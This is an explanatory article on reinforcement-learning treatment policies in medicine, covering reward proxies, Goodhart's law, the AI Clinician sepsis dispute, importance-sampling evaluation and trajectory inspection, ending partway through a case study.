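# When a learned treatment policy scores well on survival or reward and breaks clinical norms

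## Goals, proxies and rewards in learned treatment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximises a number called the reward. In medicine the decisions are treatments, and the program produces a policy, a rule that gives a treatment for each state a patient may be in. Researchers have derived policies for sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection), mechanical ventilation, insulin dosing, HIV drugs and epilepsy, some from hospital records and some from simulated patients. Hardly any of these policies have reached routine care. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes a literature in which researchers mostly use past records both to develop policies and to score them.

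The reward is a proxy for good care. Designers choose a quantity, such as survival at 90 days or a blood pressure reading, and the program maximises only that quantity. A policy can therefore score very well while recommending treatment that an intensive-care doctor would refuse to give.

### How a program learns a treatment policy

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a stay in intensive care for sepsis as a series of four-hour intervals. For a woman admitted with sepsis, the records provide 47 features every four hours, including her age, vital signs and laboratory results. Her state is a summary of these features. In each interval, the doctors choose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each has five dose levels,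 the lowest being none, which gives 25 possible actions. She also receives antibiotics, but the model does not include them. The reward is zero until the final interval, when it is +100 if she lives and −100 if she dies. A reward that comes only at the end is called a terminal reward.

The program maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones marked down:

return = Σ γᵗ rₜ

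Here rₜ is the reward at interval t, and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95 and the patient stays for 13 intervals (a little over two days), her return is 0.95¹³ × 100, or about 51, if she survives and −51 if she dies. The value of a policy is the average return over all patients. In the cohort that Gottesman and colleagues studied, 21% of patients died, so the doctors' policy had a value of about 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30.

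The discount is not clinically neutral. A patient who survives and leaves after six intervals earns about 74 instead of 51, which seems harmless, but a death after twenty intervals reduces the reward by only 36. Other things equal, a policy therefore scores higher for a slow death than a quick one, which few clinicians would state as an aim.

To choose between treatments the program needs the value of an action, written Q(s, a): the return to expect if a patient in state s gets treatment a now and whatever the policy recommends from then on. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the standard way of learning it, called Q-learning. The program holds an estimate for every pair of state and treatment and corrects it after each interval:

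Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The next state is s′, the maximum runs over the treatments a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for a high vasopressor dose in the woman's present state is 20, and four hours later she is in a state whose best treatment has an estimate of 60. No reward has arrived yet, so the bracket equals 0.95 × 60 − 20 = 37. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves from 20 to 23.7. Repeated over thousands of stays, these updates carry the effect of the final ±100 back to the estimates for early decisions. In each state, the finished policy gives the treatment with the highest Q.

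Q-learning finds the best policy only if the program tries every treatment in every state many times. It can do this in a game or a simulator, but nobody would let it give patients random doses to see what happens, so most medical work uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from records of past treatment. Many pairs of state and treatment then appear in few patients' records or none, so the estimates for those pairs are guesses. Riachi and colleagues report that these guesses tend to be too high, even when the recorded decisions came from an optimal policy. The "max" in the update rule makes this worse because it selects the highest estimate, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

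More data of the same sort would not cure the other difficulty, which is that doctors had reasons for what they did. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often. If the database does not capture how sick they were, the treatment looks lethal. Statisticians call this confounding. Newer offline algorithms hold the policy close to recorded practice and so cut down on guessing, but as Zhao points out, they cannot recover a treatment effect that the data never identified. (A simulated patient avoids confounding, since the program can try anything. What it learns is then true of the simulator.)

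Terminal rewards also have a practical drawback because one number at the end of a stay gives little indication of which of thirteen decisions mattered. Designers therefore often add a process reward, given during the stay for changes in measurements. *medR* (2026), which proposes an automated way to design rewards, uses the three designs still common in the field as baselines. These are ±100 for survival or death, rewards for step-by-step physiological improvement, and a weighted mixture of the two. For sepsis, the step-by-step rewards are based on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure in which higher is worse.

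To leave the best policy unchanged, each intermediate reward must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score of the patient's state. When these rewards are discounted by γ and summed over a stay, all the scores cancel except the first and last. If the last score is set to zero, only the first remains, and treatment cannot change it, so a policy gains nothing by raising the score midway. Riachi and colleagues note that earlier sepsis rewards based on severity measures or predicted mortality did not take this form. Under such rewards, the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one that saves the most lives.

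### The goal, the proxy and the norm

The clinical goal of treatment is survival, recovery, comfort and the avoidance of harm, as the patient and her clinicians would judge them. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, and the reward is a proxy in a form that an algorithm can maximise. Survival at 90 days is a good proxy, but it does not account for disability or later deaths. A clinical norm is a standard of accepted care, such as a dose limit, a guideline target or the practice of weaning a patient off a drug before discharge. Norms reflect extensive experience of how to reach the goal, but they are not the goal itself, and some turn out to be wrong.

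The best-known example comes from cardiology and predates the machine learning. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra, out-of-time heartbeats had a high risk of sudden death. Because some drugs suppressed these beats, most doctors inferred that the drugs must also prevent sudden death, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer recounts in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). According to Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took the drugs, although no trial had checked whether the drugs reduced deaths.

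A few sceptics wanted a trial with a placebo, but many of their colleagues thought it unethical to withhold a treatment they believed obviously worked. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead and randomised only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, so a drug had already improved the proxy in every participant. Of the 1,498 patients in the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 755 received a drug and 743 a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 on placebo.

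So the doctors who prescribed these drugs to such patients followed accepted practice and improved the proxy, but did not achieve the goal. The investigators gave half their patients a placebo, which many colleagues regarded as a departure from decent care, and those patients did better. Whether a policy agrees with accepted practice is therefore not enough to judge whether it is good or bad for patients.

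*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts CAST's warning against flecainide for patients like those in the trial, but argues that doctors extended the warning to patients with cardiomyopathies, thickened hearts or stable coronary disease without direct evidence. If the review is right, a policy that recommended the drug to some of those patients would break a norm that has little evidence behind it.

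Trial methodologists call such a proxy a surrogate endpoint, meaning a laboratory measurement or physical sign used in place of an outcome the patient would notice. Fleming and DeMets argue that a surrogate's correlation with the outcome is not enough to justify its use. The treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition. The condition can fail if the surrogate is a by-product of the disease and is not on the causal path to the outcome. It can also fail if the disease harms patients by several paths and the treatment acts only on the one the surrogate measures, or only on those it misses. Most important, in their view, the treatment may have unintended effects unrelated to the disease. They cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9% but deaths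 from other causes rose by 24%, so overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, however, simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. A proxy can therefore be reliable, but whether it is depends on the treatment as well as the disease.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In medicine, a Goodhart failure occurs when optimising a proxy breaks its link with the clinical goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which often occur together.

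*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest score also favors candidates whose error happened to raise their score. The AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in 2018, was chosen from 500 candidates by its estimated value, and the winning score in such a selection tends to be partly due to chance. Its developers ranked the candidates by a cautious lower bound, which helps.

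In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where people have observed its link with the goal. Blood pressure may track recovery at the vasopressor doses doctors ordinarily give, but not at doses they would never give. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply once the optimiser moves outside the familiar range.

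*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy and the action breaks its correlation with the goal. CAST fits this description because extra heartbeats and sudden death may both come from a damaged heart, and a drug that suppresses the beats does not repair the damage. That would explain why the drug did not help, but not the extra deaths, whose mechanism the investigators could not establish.

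*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims, such as a hospital that sends patients home too early because an insurer pays it for short stays. A learned policy can produce a similar effect without intent. Riachi and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a program that also decides which tests to order and loses reward for bad test results. It would raise its reward by ordering fewer blood tests, and a worsening infection would go undetected.

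Regressional Goodhart alone may only make a policy's results fall short of its score. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus an independent error, and both goal and error are normally distributed with equal spread. A policy that scores 10 above average on the proxy is then, on average, 5 above average on the goal, and raising the proxy further still improves the goal by half as much. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends on the normal distribution. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, extreme errors are more likely than equally extreme goal values, and proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Choosing the option with the highest score is then worse than choosing one whose score is merely good.

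In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimising a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward. They built small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states), gave each a true reward and several proxies that differed from it to varying degrees, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first, then fell once optimisation passed a critical point.

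The explanation is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and a reward is a direction through it. If the true reward and the proxy point less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn to follow it, and further steps may then lower the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. Loosely, in clinical terms, the early gains come from avoiding plainly bad care, which helps on every measure, and the later ones come from giving something up.

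The result assumes finitely many states and actions, and the optimiser in the experiments had an exact model of the environment. None of the environments was medical, so the 19.3% figure does not estimate how often treatment policies go wrong. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward falls. The rule worked in every experiment, but it requires an upper bound on the angle between proxy and true reward, and it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the bound is too small, the rule may not prevent the fall. In medicine, someone would have to set the bound by comparing the proxy with clinicians' judgement of actual care, although the proxy was meant to save clinicians from having to make that judgement.

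### Reward misspecification and estimation error

The optimiser in those experiments had perfect information, so every failure came from the reward. A policy learned from hospital records can also fail for another reason, and both kinds of failure look the same from the outside because each produces a high score and a strange recommendation.

Reward misspecification means that even the policy that truly earned the most reward would not be good care. Estimation error means that a policy would not earn the reward predicted for it, because of a fault in the data or the model. In principle, a hospital could distinguish the two by running the policy on a million patients and adding up the reward. The reward would be wrong if the total was as high as predicted but patients were worse off, while a lower total would mean the estimate was wrong.

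Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) distinguish flawed rewards from bad estimation in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. They warn that a program rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets may overdose patients with vasopressors, even if the evaluation is perfect. Their example of bad estimation is a careless analysis of severely ill patients who get fluids earlier than others and still do worse, which wrongly attributes their worse outcomes to the early fluids.

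In the running example, stays last 13 intervals, so no policy can have a value above 51, which is what it would earn if every patient survived. Yet when Gottesman and colleagues built a model from the records and used it to estimate the value of their learned policy, some estimates were near 70. A policy could earn that only if every patient survived and left in about half the usual time. The prediction was unreasonable even though survival was a reasonable reward.

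The remedies also differ. More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, but they do not fix a bad reward and may do harm, since they let the program get closer to the proxy's true maximum. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field, sensibly recommends that clinicians help design rewards from the outset, but a better reward does not remove confounding or other estimation errors.

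The term "reward hacking" is better kept for a policy that really does earn high reward through behaviour its designers did not want, because a policy that exploits quirks in the data only appears to earn it. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease, instead treats the exploitation of such quirks as the standard "reward-hacking problem" of offline learning, and names frequent rewards tied to the mechanism of disease as the principal defence. Frequent rewards do make single decisions easier to assess, but they give the program no information about why a doctor chose a drug.

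Telling the faults apart in a real study can be hard. Zhao suggests that if small changes to the reward produce qualitatively different policies, the study has found a specification problem. That seems too quick to me, because a policy can be so unstable that it will change when the reward changes, whatever the merits of the reward. Gottesman and colleagues used an automatic grouping method to sort patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points without changing the reward. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

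Some failures belong under neither heading. In the same work, a program that could decide only when to intubate (put a patient on a breathing tube) recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors as options, the excess disappeared.

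## A survival reward in sepsis, and the sickest patients left untreated

The best-known learned treatment policy is the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London. Its only reward was survival, which is closer to the clinical goal than most proxies. But policies learned in much the same way have tended to recommend little or no treatment for the patients closest to death, and critics soon said the AI Clinician did the same.

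### Fluids, vasopressors and the 65 mmHg target

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Blood vessels relax, blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors give intravenous fluid to fill the vessels, and a patient whose blood pressure stays low despite it is in septic shock. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, put hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40%. Traditionally, they write, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure (MAP) above 65 mmHg and give fluid until it brings no further improvement, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult. If the shock persists, doctors start a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the vessels.

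Both treatments can do harm. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and cause respiratory failure. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients have fluid overload. Studies have also linked high vasopressor doses to heart problems and death. According to Habli and colleagues, it is becoming clear that a single blood pressure target does not suit every patient, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. So a policy that departs from routine care is not necessarily wrong.

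### Building the AI Clinician

The developers used data from 17,083 admissions to the intensive care units of a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps with 48 variables each. They built the model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

Forty-eight variables allow too many combinations to count, so the developers used a clustering algorithm to sort the patient data into 750 groups with similar readings. Each group became a state, and two more states represented discharge and death. The possible treatments were the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor already described. The four non-zero doses of each came from the quartiles of the doses doctors had given.

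The developers then estimated the probability of each move between states by counting how often it occurred in the records. If doctors gave a certain treatment combination 200 times in one state, and in 30 of those cases the patient was in a particular other state four hours later, the model put the probability of that move at 0.15. The developers left out moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose only among treatments doctors had used with some frequency. The reward was again +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. A discount factor of 0.99 made a late death count almost as much as an early one.

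With a full table of probabilities, the program could use policy iteration. This method starts with a random policy, computes the expected return from every state, and switches each state to the treatment with the highest expected return. It repeats these steps with the new policy until no switch improves the expected return. The final policy is the best one under the model, but it is the best for patients only if the model describes them accurately.

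The developers chose the AI Clinician's policy from 500 such models and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. They used death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. The estimated median value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the policy. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

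These values are easier to judge as death rates. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' later defence of their work, gives the average record as about 14 steps, over which the discount shrinks ±100 to about ±87. A value of 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. The conversion is rough, since stays in the test hospitals may have had a different length. But even with no discount, 84.5 would mean a mortality under 8%, less than half the real figure. The developers noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, which makes it hard to believe that adjusting two familiar treatments would bring an improvement of this size.

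Komorowski and colleagues also offered as evidence a plot of mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy advised. Mortality was lowest where the two doses matched and rose on both sides. Gottesman and colleagues drew similar plots for their own learned policy, a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anybody. All three produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Doctors give sicker patients larger doses, so mortality rises with the dose whichever policy is used for comparison. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their plot has another weakness, because it counts a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match.

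### Little treatment for the patients most likely to die

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, applied a standard learning algorithm to 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, who have the worst organ failure and whom doctors treat most aggressively. The researchers do not say how often this happened. It happened because the records contained hardly any very sick patients who had gone untreated, whereas the excess of intubation in the same work had a different cause.

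In a hypothetical example, survival earns a reward of +100 and death −100. Of 1,000 patients in the sickest state who received full treatment, 400 survived. Without discounting, the value of treatment is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. Ten other patients in that state received no treatment and six survived, so the value of no treatment is +20. The algorithm picks the action with the higher value, so it withholds treatment from everyone in that state.

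Six survivors out of ten could be luck. If untreated patients in this state had a 30% chance of surviving, six or more of ten would survive about one time in twenty. That risk is small for a single comparison, but the algorithm compares up to 25 treatments in every state. If fifteen of them had each been given to ten patients with a 30% chance of surviving, there would be about an even chance that at least one had six or more survivors.

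Requiring a higher minimum number of cases gives some protection against luck. The AI Clinician's minimum of five would include the ten untreated patients. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilt the model as a public test environment for learning algorithms and raised the minimum to 20, which would exclude those patients.

But no threshold helps if the ten patients differed from the thousand, as they might if the state mixes patients in shock with milder cases that had similar readings.

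| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| In shock | 361 of 950 survived (38%) | 0 of 2 survived |
| Milder | 39 of 50 survived (78%) | 6 of 8 survived (75%) |
| Whole state | 400 of 1,000 survived (40%) | 6 of 10 survived (60%) |

Treated patients survive more often than untreated ones in both groups, but less often in the state as a whole, because the patients doctors left untreated were mostly the milder ones. This is confounding by severity. With a hundred times as many untreated patients in the same proportions, 600 out of 1,000 would survive, and the algorithm would withhold treatment based on evidence that looked excellent.

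Liu and colleagues found mixed states of this kind in the Boston data. When they clustered patients in the ordinary way, patients in septic shock often shared a state with patients who were not, although doctors gave the two groups very different vasopressor doses. The doctors evidently used information that the states did not preserve. Policies learned from such states tend to recommend less fluid and vasopressor.

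To address this, they weighted the variables before clustering, giving the most weight to those most closely correlated with treatment, diagnosis and death. In the new states, patients with and without shock had received more similar doses. The resulting policy recommended the largest fluid volumes in septic shock more often than doctors did, but the highest vasopressor doses less often.

This reduced the bias but probably did not remove it. Even with the new states, the estimated value of a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid was not significantly different from that of the doctors' treatment. Liu and colleagues also resampled the same patients many times and calculated, with 99% confidence, that 69.9% of the doctors' recorded decisions were worse than the policy's choice. Resampling measures chance variation, but as they acknowledge, it cannot detect a bias built into the data.

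One of the AI Clinician's safeguards may have added to the problem. Its developers excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment as futile. They identified these patients by a stopped vasopressor and a death within 24 hours of the end of the data. This was sensible, since those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. But it also removed very sick patients who had gone without a vasopressor and died, which made the remaining untreated patients look healthier.

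### Weighted importance sampling

The dispute over the AI Clinician turned largely on its scoring method. Nobody had treated patients by the new policy, so the developers had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives each patient i a weight:

wᵢ = Πₜ π₁(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the treatment the patient received at step t, in state sₜ. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would give that treatment in that state, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. Multiplying the ratios for all the steps gives the weight. The policy's estimated value is then the weighted average of the patients' returns, Gᵢ:

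WIS = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In a hypothetical example, a policy that never gives a drug is scored on five patients with two steps each. At each step, doctors give no drug to 80% of mild patients and 10% of patients in shock.

| Patient | Drugs received | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild | None | (1 / 0.8)² = 1.56 | +100 |
| B, mild | None | (1 / 0.8)² = 1.56 | +100 |
| C, in shock | At both steps | 0 | +100 |
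| D, in shock | At both steps | 0 | −100 |
| E, in shock | At both steps | 0 | −100 |

Three of the five patients survived, so the doctors' treatment has a value of 20. The no-drug policy has a WIS value of (156 + 156) / (1.56 + 1.56) = 100, a perfect score, because every patient who needed a drug had received one and so dropped out of the sum.

In principle WIS corrects for this. If the records also included patient F, who was in shock, received nothing at either step and died, F's weight would be (1 / 0.1)² = 100, because F stands in for all the similar patients whom doctors treated. The policy's score would fall to about −94. But the correction depends on having such patients in the records, and doctors seldom leave a patient in shock untreated. It also depends on how the states group patients. If F's readings had put F in the same state as the mild patients, the weight would have been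 only 1.56 and the no-drug policy would have scored 33, against 0 for the doctors.

The same thing happens in data from real patients. When Gottesman and colleagues applied one weighted estimator to the Boston data, never treating anyone seemed to outperform every other policy, including their learned policy. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) points to several sepsis studies in which a no-drug policy scored well by the same methods that researchers use to justify learned policies.

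A learned policy normally names one treatment for each state, so a single disagreement with the doctor would reduce a patient's weight in the estimate to zero. To avoid this, the AI Clinician's developers scored a softened version of the policy that gave the advised treatment 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24. One disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, other things equal, so the estimate can depend on relatively few patients.

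### The critics and the developers' reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, started from a plot in the AI Clinician paper that compared the estimated values of the doctors' treatment, the learned policy, random doses and no drugs across the 500 models. In most of the models, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They thought this made no sense for patients with sepsis and suspected a fault in the model or the scoring.

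The critics had asked for the code in October 2018 but did not yet have it, so they rebuilt the method from the published description. They used 5,366 patients from the Boston database, 40% of whom died. To ensure that every patient had needed treatment, they included only those who had received both fluids and vasopressors. They also shortened the steps to one hour, because vasopressors act almost at once and a four-hour summary can hide a collapse in blood pressure that doctors quickly reversed. The summary would then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and a program could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

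The best policy they learned had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to cutting mortality from 40% to 30%. They then plotted its recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's MAP was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

Jeter and colleagues put much of the blame on importance sampling. When doctors do everything they can for a dying patient and the patient dies, the death counts fully against the doctors but hardly at all against a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because the patient's weight under that policy is tiny. A policy can therefore avoid being penalized for deaths in hard cases by recommending different treatment from what the doctors gave. Jeter and colleagues thought easy cases also raised the policy's score, since nearly two-thirds of the AI Clinician's patients never received a vasopressor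 and doing nothing was often right. They also objected that a reward for survival alone leaves out blood pressure.

Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, accepted the critics' reading of the plot but rejected their conclusion. They explained that when WIS scores a no-drug policy, it discards the data from patients who received a drug. It therefore scores that policy only on the healthiest patients, and the result cannot be compared with the values for the doctors or the AI Clinician. They also argued that a policy shaped by a bias towards healthy, untreated patients would mostly have recommended no treatment, whereas theirs gave more vasopressor on average than the doctors did.

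The developers also denied that the critics had reproduced their work, because the critics had used their own model and less than a third as many patients. The critics had included only patients who received both treatments, which left out much of the problem of when to start a treatment, a decision the developers consider one of the hardest in medicine. The plot showed a single selected patient, whose case was unusual. The doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so some circumstance missing from the data probably explained both their decisions and the record.

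To show that the AI Clinician did not give eccentric advice, the developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the action it advised. They also tested the model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of them died, compared with 22.5% in the data.

On the patients who had never received a vasopressor, the developers replied that the critics were treating doctors' decisions as the gold standard. They suggested that perhaps more patients should have had a low dose, and cited a recent randomised trial in which early vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock. They conceded that four-hour steps were coarse, but defended long-term survival as the outcome that matters to patients. They repeated that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept that needed prospective trials and was not ready for clinical use.

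### Which arguments stand

The developers are right to object that the critics relied on a single patient and a substitute model. One patient's chart can show that a method sometimes makes a bad recommendation, but not how often, and the recommendations in this chart came from a policy other than the AI Clinician's. Still, the critics' changes do not obviously explain the result. Every patient in their cohort had needed a vasopressor at some point, and hourly time steps should have made low blood pressure easier to detect.

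The developers' point about average doses is also sound, and *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* supports it. That paper presents later policies of the same general kind and reports that doctors gave no treatment about 25% of the time, more often than any of the learned policies did. But the 2018 work raised a concern about patients with the highest SOFA scores, who are a small minority. A policy could start low doses in many moderately ill patients, withhold treatment from the few in the deepest shock, and still raise the average. The developers' reply doesn't break the doses down by severity, which would be needed to settle the question.

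Their explanation of the no-drug score is correct, but it weakens their own result. If WIS can rank no treatment above the doctors because it scores the two on different patients, the same objection applies to the comparison of 84.5 with 56.9. The AI Clinician recommends different treatments from a no-drug policy, but that does not answer the objection, because its score still depends mostly on patients whose doctors had largely agreed with it, and those patients may not have been as sick as the rest.

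The critics attribute too much to importance sampling. The program computed each policy by policy iteration, without importance weights. The developers used weighted importance sampling only afterwards, to choose among the 500 candidates and score the winner. It can explain why a bad policy might score well, but not why a program would learn one, which lucky outcomes after rare treatments and confounding by severity can explain.

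The figure of 513 states is only partly reassuring, because in the other 237, nearly a third of the total, no more than 5% of clinicians had taken the advised action. The training set contained about 13,700 patients with roughly 14 steps each. That gives about 260 decisions per state on average, 5% of which is 13. In a typical state among the 237, the policy's preferred treatment therefore depended on about a dozen cases at most, close to the ten untreated patients in the invented example.

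The simulation was an easy test to pass because the model consists of counts of what happened when doctors chose the treatment. Simulating doctors' choices should therefore reproduce about the observed death rate, but it does not test what would happen under a different treatment policy.

In Choudhary and colleagues' rebuilt model, survival was 78% under the doctors' policy, 88% under the best policy, and also 78% when the program picked treatments at random. They attribute the random policy's result to the model containing only treatments doctors used often, which makes even a random choice reasonable. Confounding may also contribute. The model estimates each dose's results from patients doctors thought it suited, and a random policy's estimated survival reflects those results even though the policy doesn't select patients. Liu and colleagues conclude that doctors with better information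 than the program may get better outcomes than a policy with a higher estimated value.

Where policies do leave the sickest patients untreated, the cause is estimation error. Survival was a reasonable reward, and a policy that maximised it would treat patients in shock if treatment helped them. A hospital that followed the policy in the invented example would see many deaths, and the return would correctly reflect them by falling far below the predicted +20. This is not reward hacking, because the policy would not actually earn the reward, although Jeter and colleagues suggest that a program can learn to "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases.

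The choice of reward makes the error more likely, because a terminal reward gives little information about individual decisions. The blood pressure reward that the critics wanted would give much more, but maintaining blood pressure is further from the clinical goal than keeping the patient alive.

### Sepsis policies since 2025

Researchers still use the same data and methods. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a new algorithm on the Boston database with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses WIS to compare a policy's advice with doctors' treatment in 6,928 patients from a newer version of that database.

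Some recent work breaks down its policies' recommendations by severity, which the 2019 exchange did not do. The policy in *medDreamer* (2025) generally recommends more vasopressor as SOFA scores rise, as doctors do. But among patients with scores of 15 or more, it never recommended a higher dose than the doctors had given. These patients may already have been receiving the highest dose level, or some of the old bias against treatment may remain. The plot alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

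*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) replaces the survival reward with one learned from clinical narratives. Its policy tends to recommend minimal treatment for patients with SOFA scores below 8, and moderate fluid with selective use of vasopressors for the rest. Doctors mostly gave low-intensity treatment to both groups, so the learned policy increases treatment for sicker patients more clearly than doctors did. This is more clinically plausible than leaving those patients untreated, but it does not establish that they would live longer.

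## Recovery predicted while the patient is still on vasopressors

A few lucky outcomes after a rare treatment can also make a policy recommend too much treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst, Kanjilal and Sontag) found this when it rebuilt the AI Clinician from its developers' code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions from the same Boston database. The rebuilt policy recommended vasopressors for many patients whom doctors usually treated without them. Its underlying model also predicted that patients would survive and leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, although doctors normally wean patients off the drugs and monitor them for a while before discharge.

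### How trajectory inspection works

Ji and colleagues first chose cases using two rules. The first was meant to find rare and aggressive advice. They identified 15 states in which doctors had given the policy's preferred treatment at most 1% of the time. In the ten where it was rarest, they compared the advised doses with the usual ones and picked a state with a large gap. The second rule was meant to find predictions that seemed too good. For each real patient in the test data, they simulated five courses from the same starting state and compared the rewards with what really happened. They then picked a starting state where the difference was among the largest.

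To simulate a course, the program looks up the policy's treatment for the patient's current state, draws the next state at random from the model's transition probabilities, and repeats this until the patient survives or dies, or 20 steps have passed. The researchers read the simulated courses alongside the patient's real chart and full clinical notes. If something looks medically wrong, they search the whole dataset to find out how common it is and what causes it.

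The notes make this check useful because an off-policy score comes from the same processed variables that the policy learned from, so it can't reveal anything those variables leave out. But both rules deliberately select extreme cases, and two patients are too few to estimate how often a policy goes wrong. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate the frequency from counts across the dataset. Their counts describe a rebuilt policy, so the figures for the published AI Clinician may differ somewhat.

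### Two patients

The patient found in the search for aggressive advice was a woman who had just had coronary bypass surgery. About eight hours into her stay, doctors started fluids and a vasopressor, and by hour 20 they had greatly reduced or stopped both. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and doctors gave her diuretics to remove the excess. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

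Her state at hour 20 was close to normal apart from a slightly raised white cell count. That state occurs 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open. They did this 161 times. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which doctors had chosen six times. That much fluid could have made her lungs worse.

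All six patients who received the combination survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment (92%). If the combination made no difference, all six would still survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶). The policy therefore ranked the combination above the usual treatment based on a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference could also reflect which patients doctors chose to give the combination to.

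The simulated courses were odd too. In two of the five, the woman left intensive care within four hours of the vasopressor dose, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed at the step after the dose, although vasopressors act within half an hour and her real pressure had risen soon after doctors gave her one.

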